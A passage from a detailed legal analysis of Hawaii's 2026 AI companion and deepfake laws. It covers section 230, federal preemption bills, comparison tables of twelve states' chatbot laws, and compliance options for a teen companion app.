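According to the Pew Research Center's *Judge strikes down California law restricting AI deepfake content during elections* (2025), a federal judge ruled in August 2025 that section 230 barred a California law requiring platforms to remove reported election deepfakes within 72 hours. Section 230 protects platforms from liability for other people's content. Act 247 avoids this conflict with section 230 because it doesn't require platforms to act on a victim's complaint.

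Section 230 is a weak defense to Act 248. An operator could argue that a user wrote the character or that another company supplied the model. But section 230 doesn't protect a company from liability for content it helped to create, and duties such as providing parental tools don't depend on who created the content.

The Constitution also limits state laws that discriminate against businesses from other states or place clearly excessive burdens on interstate commerce. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warned that nearly 100 state chatbot bills could produce a patchwork that complicates compliance. That is a reason for Congress to act, but inconvenience alone doesn't make differing state laws unconstitutional. In 2023, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork, even though most of the affected farms were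 in other states.

Act 248 treats Hawaii and mainland operators alike. Its one avoidable weakness is that it does not limit "operator" or "user" to people or services in Hawaii. Read literally, the Act governs a Texan's conversation with a Texas company's chatbot, though a court would almost certainly limit it to companions that people use in Hawaii.

### The federal position in December 2026

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. The order didn't invalidate any state law, because a president can't do that alone. It also called for a proposal for a federal law that would preempt, or override, state AI rules, except lawful state protections for children.

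That exception covers only the proposed legislation, so it doesn't stop the task force from suing over a child safety law. It also does little to shield the parts of Act 248 that protect adults, such as the general notice and the crisis protocol.

Congress has considered bills that take opposing approaches. The House passed the KIDS Act by 267 to 117 on June 29, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). The bill would override only state laws that conflict with it, and would expressly preserve those that give minors greater protection. In the version described in Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026), the bill's chatbot section, the SAFE BOTS Act, would have required a break reminder after three hours. An operator that reminded minors every hour could comply with both the federal bill and Hawaii's AI companion law.

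The KIDS Act could strengthen enforcement in Hawaii. Its chatbot section would cover users a company "should have known" were minors, which is close to the standard Tobin wanted. State attorneys general could sue under it after notifying the Federal Trade Commission.

Other proposals would override state laws. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House bill from June, would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Hawaii could argue that Act 248 regulates a finished consumer product rather than AI development. A Senate draft that Stan described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) would also have overridden state AI laws.

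Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reports that the White House and Senator Marsha Blackburn discussed trading some preemption for child safety measures and the NO FAKES Act. The NO FAKES Act is the greater threat to Act 247 because its 2025 text would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works. The text makes an exception for laws already in force in January 2025, but Act 247 was not in force then.

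None of these bills had become law by early December. A Senate committee advanced its own child safety bills, including rules on chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In mid-November, senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defense bill, according to Mollenkamp's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026).

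### Whether anyone has sued

Nobody appears to have challenged Act 248 in court by early December 2026. Whether anyone has challenged Act 247 is less certain, because a defendant can raise the First Amendment in any private suit, and such a case may attract little attention. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026) concerns Act 11, a separate law on political speech by corporations and other organizations.

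An operator could challenge Act 248 without waiting to be penalized. Park let O'Brien sue because she reasonably feared enforcement and was censoring herself, and the state had not ruled out acting against her. An early challenge to Act 247 would be harder because private individuals do most of the enforcing. A publisher could still try suing the attorney general over her power to seek injunctions.

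### The clauses ranked

The table ranks the clauses from least to most vulnerable to a legal challenge. The ranking assumes a court would treat an AI companion's replies as speech, which is the less favorable assumption for Hawaii.

| Clause | Main reason for its rank | Best argument the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Screen time and account tools | They regulate a product feature | Parental control may deter older teenagers from speaking freely |
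| Deepfakes in advertisements | States have long protected people's identities in advertising | The victim needn't prove harm or deception |
| Unpredictable rewards | The rule concerns timing, not a message | Rewards are part of a game's creative design |
| AI notice | It is a plain fact about a product | A label intrudes on fiction |
| Crisis protocol and referral | It serves a compelling interest, and operators choose the words | The state is still forcing companies to deliver a message |
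| Seeming human in a crisis | A false belief could stop someone from getting help | The rule restricts role play that a user chose |
| Sexual content for minors | States have more power to protect children from it | The definition has no exception for serious works |
| Claims of professional care | Most such claims are false | The ban also covers true ones |
| Annual reports | Operators mostly report facts | *X Corp.* limits compelled reports about content |
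| Evidence-based measurement | The Act gives almost no guidance | Measuring is conduct, and recognized methods exist |
| Deepfakes that cause harm | Harm includes distress, even without a false claim | The exemptions protect most valuable speech |
| Encouraging violence | The rule isn't limited to imminent violence | It requires only reasonable measures |
| Attorney general's deepfake injunctions | The wording leaves too much to her discretion | A court can read in the Act's other requirements |
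| Discouraging minors from leaving | It may favor a viewpoint, and has no exceptions | It targets manipulation of children |

Both Acts are severable, so a court can strike down one clause and leave the others in force. If a court struck down the ban on discouraging minors from leaving, for example, operators would still have to show minors the AI label. But every duty in Act 248 depends on the definition of an AI companion, so the state could not enforce any of them if a court found the phrase "human-like relationship" in that definition too vague.

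## Meeting Hawaii's rules alongside those of other states

A company that offers an AI companion across the United States must comply with Act 248 and the laws of at least eleven other states. One version of the product can satisfy all of these laws for adults, but a single national version for teenagers would probably have to omit the memory and emotional questions that make it a companion.

In June, *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) called the state laws "more alike than they are different." Most have a few rules for all users, typically an AI notice and a suicide protocol, and extra rules for minors. Since then, California and New York have adopted much stricter rules for minors, which begin in 2027.

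### Twelve states compared

The first table covers seven laws from five states. New York has two. Its 2025 law covers users of all ages, and AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces it. Its 2026 law on minors is S9051B, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026). California also has two. They are Senate Bill 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), and Senate Bill 1119, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Washington and Oregon have one each, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) and the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026).

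| Law | Duties begin | Systems covered | AI notice | When the rules for minors apply | Crisis duty | Private suits | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, Act 248 | July 14, 2026 | Three-part definition, no listed exemptions | Adults: if a reasonable person would be fooled. Minors: a label, or at the start and hourly | Knowledge or reasonable certainty | Referral, evidence-based measurement | No | $500 to $10,000 per violation |
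| New York, 2025 | November 5, 2025 | Same definition, three exclusions | Everyone: at the start and every three hours | No special rules | Detection, referral | No | Up to $15,000 per day |
| New York, S9051B | January 1, 2027 | Nearly any chatbot that can discuss more than one narrow purpose | No set interval | To everyone, until an age check shows that the user is an adult | No outputs to minors that promote suicide | No | Up to $25,000 per violation |
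| California, SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Human-like chatbots that can meet social needs, three exclusions | Adults: as in Hawaii. Minors: every three hours, until SB 1119 repeals this | Knowledge | Referral, published protocol, evidence-based measurement | Yes, $1,000 per violation or actual damages | None listed |
| California, SB 1119 | Mostly July 1, 2027 | Same as SB 243 | Minors: periodically | To everyone, unless the operator determines age | Referral, plus a parent alert or direct access to 988 in an emergency | Yes, for actual harm to a child | Up to $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |
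| Washington | January 1, 2027 | Human-like chatbots that can sustain a relationship, four exclusions | Everyone: at the start and every three hours. Minors: hourly | Knowledge, or a chatbot directed to minors | Referral, published protocol, eating disorders included | Yes, for actual damages | Those in the state's consumer protection act |
| Oregon | January 1, 2027 | Definition close to Hawaii's, three exclusions | Adults: as in Hawaii. Minors: every three hours | Knowledge or reason to believe | Link to 988, published protocol, follow-up based on clinical best practices | Yes, $1,000 per violation or actual damages | None |

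Washington courts can also triple a plaintiff's damages, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). Oregon's law gives the attorney general no role, so only injured users can enforce it, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*. In Hawaii, the attorney general enforces the law and injured users cannot.

New York's 2025 law requires a notice stating only that the user is not communicating with a human (New York State Senate, *Notifications*, 2025). Contrary to some descriptions of the law, the notice doesn't have to state that the companion can't feel emotion.

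Summaries by Tobey and colleagues and by MultiState show the main differences for the other seven states. The dates for Nebraska and Idaho come from Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), and the date for Colorado comes from the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026).

| State | Duties begin | Systems covered | AI notice | Minors | Crisis protocol |
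|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | January 1, 2027 | Public chatbots that mainly simulate conversation | Everyone: every three hours | Operators must estimate age | Escalation for repeated or severe signs |
| Connecticut | 2027 | Chatbots that simulate conversation | Adults: every three hours. Minors: hourly | No companion that is foreseeably capable of listed harms | Also covers harm to others |
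| Georgia | 2027 | Human-like chatbots that sustain relationships | Everyone: every three hours | Operators must estimate age if the risk of sexual content justifies it | Escalation, eating disorders included |
| Nebraska and Idaho | July 1, 2027 | Same as Colorado | Minors: every three hours | No duty to estimate age | Referral |
| Iowa | 2027 | Same as Colorado | Everyone: every three hours | No duty to estimate age | Referral |
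| Rhode Island | 2027 | Same as Georgia | Everyone: every three hours | No special rules | Also covers harm to others |

The Colorado, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho bills, which have since become law, all limited who could sue, according to Transformer's comparison in March. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill.

The definitions matter most to companies with general assistants. ChatGPT may fall outside Hawaii's Act, but Colorado's law targets general-purpose consumer chatbots, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Lawyers disagree about Connecticut. Tobey and colleagues list it among the states with the broadest definitions, but Eichen and Leong don't, so a company with a general assistant should check the Connecticut statute.

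### Whether only Oregon and Hawaii refer to clinical methods

Tobey and colleagues, lawyers at DLA Piper, wrote on September 1 that Oregon's law requires "clinical best practices" and that Hawaii's is the only other law that refers to clinical practice even indirectly, by requiring "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation.

That is wrong, because California's Senate Bill 243 has required "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" since January 2026. Senate Bill 1119 leaves that requirement in place and also defines disordered eating by "widely adopted clinical standards or guidelines", though the governor signed it nine days after the lawyers' article appeared.

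Hawaii's version is still somewhat stricter because it also covers the risk of self-harm and appears among the operator's duties to users. California's version appears in the section on annual reports, so an operator there could argue that it applies only to how the company gathers figures for the state.

The shared wording could make Hawaii's duty less vague. Injured users can sue in California, so a court there may interpret "evidence-based methods" before any Hawaii court does. Its ruling wouldn't bind Hawaii courts, but an operator whose method a California court had accepted would have a good defense in Hawaii, as long as the method also covered self-harm.

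### What is distinctive about Hawaii's law

Hawaii gave operators no time to prepare after the governor signed. Oregon allowed nine months, California allowed 80 days for Senate Bill 243, and New York gives companies 65 days for S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28.

Act 248 also has no list of exempt products, which matters most for devices and games. Oregon exempts a stand-alone device that works as a speaker and voice command interface, so the maker of a talking bear could argue that the toy is exempt there even if it sustains a relationship with a child. In Hawaii the same bear is probably an AI companion. California and Washington exempt such devices only if they don't sustain a relationship.

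Hawaii's rule against encouraging serious violence protects users of all ages. The New York, California, Washington and Oregon laws have no such rule for adults. California's Senate Bill 1119 more broadly covers encouragement of "physical or severe emotional harm to others", but only when the user is a child. Connecticut and Rhode Island address violence by requiring a response when users express an intent to harm someone.

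The lack of private suits is less unusual, because only the attorney general can enforce New York's two laws. Hawaii goes further and bars anyone from using Act 248 to support a private suit under another law. California's narrower rule stops private plaintiffs from basing a claim under its unfair competition law on a violation of Senate Bill 1119.

Hawaii's definition of an operator is also unusual. Read literally, it covers only those who both develop a companion and make it available to users, although Eichen and Leong wrote that under all these laws, whoever makes the chatbot available is responsible. The radio station that hired a studio to build its chatbot might therefore escape Hawaii's Act, but it would be an operator in Washington, Oregon and California if the chatbot met their definitions.

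### California's new rules for minors

California's Senate Bill 1119, also called Adam's Law, lets operators either determine each user's age or give every user the protections for children.

According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), another California law requires phone and computer operating systems to ask for a user's age at setup and pass an age bracket (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult) to apps. An app that receives this signal is legally treated as knowing the user's age range. Where there is no usable signal, as on many websites, the operator must use another method. The state's proposed rules for social media companies would not accept a user's own statement of age.

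For children, the law turns off memory between conversations and push notifications by default. It also limits each session to one hour and total use to two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, so a teenager with no linked parent account keeps them. (For users aged 16 and over, an operator can turn on memory by default if it has controls that keep old conversations from weakening its safeguards.)

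Operators must also take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behavior toward children. Hawaii's conference committee deleted similar limits on many of these behaviors, such as expressing romantic interest, claiming sentience and encouraging emotional reliance. Large operators need independent audits by 2029, but those with under $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

California appears to have a six-month gap in its duties to minors. Senate Bill 1119 takes effect on January 1, 2027 and repeals the older duties to known minors, including the three-hour reminder, but most of their replacements do not begin until July 1. An operator that relaxed its product nationwide during the gap would violate Hawaii's Act.

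### New York's twelve banned features

S9051B bans twelve kinds of feature for minors. The second column shows whether Act 248 would allow the same behavior toward a known minor.

| Banned in New York | Under Act 248 |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions | Mostly allowed outside a crisis |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | Allowed, except claims of professional mental health care |
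| Personal opinions or emotional appeals | Allowed, unless they discourage leaving |
| Flattery or sycophancy | Allowed, except sexual comments |
| Unprompted questions or comments about emotions | Allowed |
| Using health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago | Allowed |
| Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical nature | Partly limited by the AI notice |
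| Other features that the attorney general adds by regulation | No equivalent |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Partly covered by the crisis protocol |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | Allowed |
| Putting engagement ahead of safety limits | Allowed, except random rewards and discouraging leaving |
| Sexually explicit content | Partly limited, but not most written stories |

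The ban extends well beyond companion apps to any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". An assistant for research or technical help is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics, so ChatGPT and Gemini probably aren't exempt.

*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who said several categories are broad or undefined and questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, if a 16-year-old asks a chatbot which paragraph of her essay is best, its answer could count as a personal opinion even if it is honest, or as flattery if it is generous.

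An operator can offer the banned features only after an approved age check has shown that the user isn't a minor. Until the attorney general's rules take effect, a user's own statement is enough to prove that she is a minor but not that she is an adult. Operators must offer more than one method, including at least one that doesn't rely on government ID or that keeps the user anonymous. Immediately after the check, they must delete the information they collected, unless another law requires them to keep it.

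### The strictest rule for each duty

| Duty | Strictest rule | Does meeting it satisfy Hawaii? |
|---|---|---|
| AI notice to adults | Washington: at the start and every three hours, and no claims to be human | Yes |
| AI notice to minors | Washington: at the start and hourly | Only with a break reminder added, or with a permanent label |
| Identifying minors | New York: a check before anyone gets a banned feature | Yes, since Hawaii requires no check |
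| Suicide and self-harm | Oregon: detection, a 988 link and clinically based follow-up | Yes, if the method also measures the risk of self-harm |
| Encouraging violence | California for minors, Hawaii for adults | Only if the operator also protects adults |
| Claims of professional care | Hawaii for mental health, Colorado for other professions | Colorado's rule may not be enough, because Hawaii's also covers unlicensed counselors |
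| Rewards for minors | Oregon: no rewards or affirmations meant to prolong use, even on a regular schedule | Yes, if the operator removes them completely |
| Discouraging minors from leaving | Hawaii: no such outputs | Other states' "reasonable measures" may not be enough |
| Sexual content for minors | New York: none, including written descriptions | Only if the operator also limits sexual comments on the user's body |
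| Parental tools | California: default limits that only a parent can change | Only if the minor also has tools |
| Reports | Oregon and Washington: published online | No, Hawaii requires a separate report |

Hawaii's rule on leaving is the strictest but covers fewer messages than Washington's and California's laws, which also cover suggestions that a child needs to return frequently. An operator should therefore filter for the broader set of messages and use a prewritten goodbye to meet Hawaii's standard.

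Hawaii's and California's rules on parental tools almost conflict. Hawaii requires tools that let both users and parents manage screen time, while California lets only a parent change the default time limits. An operator can satisfy both by letting a teenager set a personal limit below the parent's and manage her other account settings.

Colorado may help settle what "reasonable measures" means. In August, its attorney general proposed rules that list what the state would consider, including whether effective safeguards were available and whether the company tested its product, monitored it, fixed problems and kept records. Tobey and colleagues expect the final rules to influence courts and regulators elsewhere.

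### Laws on therapy chatbots

At least eight states have separate laws on chatbots that provide mental health care or claim to. Tobey and colleagues list Nevada, Utah, Illinois, Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont. Tennessee's law, in force since July 1, 2026, prohibits AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick.

Some of these laws restrict the care itself, while Act 248 restricts only claims of professional care. Illinois requires a licensed professional to conduct any therapy that a company offers to the public, so a chatbot can't provide it alone. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits what companies can do with users' data.

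Some of the companion laws also restrict chatbots from providing mental health care to minors. Connecticut forbids companies to offer minors a companion that is foreseeably capable of "offering mental health services", with narrow exceptions. California's Senate Bill 1119 requires reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and is subject to federal medical device and health privacy laws. Hawaii's Act has no exception for well-tested therapy chatbots.

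A company that wants to offer the same companion in every state should keep it from diagnosing or treating anyone. The companion can still listen, give general information and suggest professional help.

### A companion app for ages 13 and up

Suppose a company runs a companion app for people aged 13 and up. The companion remembers details of users' lives, asks every evening how they feel, and gives them coins for visiting each day. The company wants to know by July 2027 whether it can run one version everywhere.

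The company should first set up its age check. On phones, it can use California's age signal, which also identifies children under 13 so that the app can turn them away. But the signal relies on the age someone entered when setting up the device. New York might treat that as a user's own statement, which can't prove adulthood there. The company should therefore offer adults a second method, such as an age estimate from a photo, with an alternative for people the software misjudges. Eichen and Leong write that Colorado's draft rules would probably accept largely the same methods as California.

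One adult version can then work nationwide. At the start and every three hours, it displays the notice "You're chatting with an AI. Its messages are artificially generated and don't come from a human." It also displays the warning California requires, that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. The company trains the companion not to claim to be human, pose as a professional or encourage violence. The companion's crisis protocol follows Oregon's, but also covers eating disorders to meet Washington's and Georgia's rules, and threats to others to meet Connecticut's and Rhode Island's.

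Adults lose fairly little. They can keep the memory, the evening questions and the romance, but the companion will go along less readily with a user who wants to pretend it is human.

The teenage version is much harder to standardize across states. In Hawaii, the companion can tell a 15-year-old that it missed her and ask about yesterday's breakup. New York would prohibit both messages. California's rules fall between the two. A parent can turn memory back on, but the companion still can't simulate romance or encourage her to rely on it for emotional support. The daily coins are legal in Hawaii, but Oregon's law covers them if their purpose is to keep her using the app.

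The company has three main options for teenagers:

1. Apply New York's rules everywhere, with California's time limits, Oregon's limits on rewards and Hawaii's rule on leaving.
2. Run different versions in different states.
3. Close the app to everyone under 18.

Under the first option, the teenage version of the app couldn't ask unprompted emotional questions or use personal information from earlier sessions. It would no longer be much of a companion, and it would probably fall outside Hawaii's definition. The company should still follow Hawaii's rules for minors, in case a court judges the app as a whole. It would also have to test the teenage version against Connecticut's list of harms, because precautions may not be enough there if the companion is still foreseeably capable of those harms.

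The time limits would largely replace Hawaii's hourly reminders. If the 15-year-old started chatting at 4:00 p.m., her session would end by 5:00. If her parents raised the limit, the app would have to start sending her the reminders or show the label.

New York's limit on memory could make the suicide protocol worse. A good detector should connect a girl's worrying remark on Friday with one from Monday, but a feature that did this would violate S9051B, which has no exception for safety. California's law avoids this problem because its definition of memory excludes information necessary for a child's safety. In New York, the company could argue that a separate risk detector isn't a feature of the companion, but the attorney general should settle this by regulation. If she doesn't, the company may have good reason to use a different detector outside New York.

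The second option keeps more of the product but requires the company to know where its users are, which a small company could easily get wrong. New York's law applies only to users who are physically in the state, so a Honolulu teenager on vacation in Manhattan should get the New York version and can return to the Hawaii version at home.

The third option is probably the cheapest. In California, a company that excludes children avoids most of Senate Bill 1119's requirements, though it still has to check ages and publish how it does so. Excluding children doesn't exempt the company in Hawaii, where Act 248's protections could still apply to a child who got past the check and then revealed her age.

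Suppose that the app begs 40 known minors not to leave, 500 times in total, in each of four states after the new laws take effect. The maximum state penalties, or the minimum damages in Oregon, would be:

| State | If each plea is a violation | If each child is a violation |
|---|---|---|
| New York | $12.5 million | $1 million |
| California, negligent | $2.5 million | $200,000 |
| California, intentional | $7.5 million | $600,000 |
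| Hawaii | $5 million | $400,000 |
| Oregon | $500,000 | $40,000 |

In Oregon, the users would have to sue and show an injury, and the company could argue that it had taken reasonable measures. California families could also sue, but a child whose only harm is emotional must prove serious emotional distress. New York's penalties give a company the strongest reason to design for that state first.

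Some of the paperwork will differ by state whatever the company chooses. Hawaii's report goes to its health department, while California's goes to its Office of Suicide Prevention starting in July 2027. Oregon and Washington require companies to publish their referral counts and protocols online. Hawaii's officials will therefore be able to read those protocols months before the first Hawaii reports.

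### One national rule or many state laws

The first argument for a single rule is the cost of complying with many. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states and describes an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape". A five-person startup can't assign lawyers to follow them all, as a large company can. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the American Innovators Network similarly objected that Senate Bill 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on startups.

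The state laws also protect children unequally. Hawaii allows an AI companion to tell a 14-year-old every day that it loves her, while New York does not, even though the practice, if harmful, is harmful in both states.

The main argument for letting states differ is that they can pass laws and fix them quickly. Congress has done little so far. California replaced its rules for minors less than a year after they took effect, and Hawaii borrowed its definition from New York. Gluck expects that other states may copy either California's or New York's approach when legislatures reconvene in 2027.

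States could in theory also learn which rules work by comparing, for example, Washington's hourly notices with Oregon's three-hour ones. But the reports these states require won't show how long teenagers keep chatting or whether they become dependent. Without better data, a legislature that copies another state's rules will mostly be relying on that state's guesses.

A national standard makes the most sense for the technical parts, such as age signals, report forms and what counts as a referral. Hawaii has no local reason to count referrals differently from Oregon. In its comments on Colorado's law, the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) likewise asked for flexible age estimation rules that work across states.

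The case for a single national standard is weaker for rules on what a companion may say to a teenager, because nobody yet knows which of those rules help. A national standard adopted now could spread a mistake like New York's missing safety exception to the whole country. A national minimum that let states go further would protect a teenager in Honolulu and still allow New York to try something stricter, but companies would have to comply with New York's rules as well.
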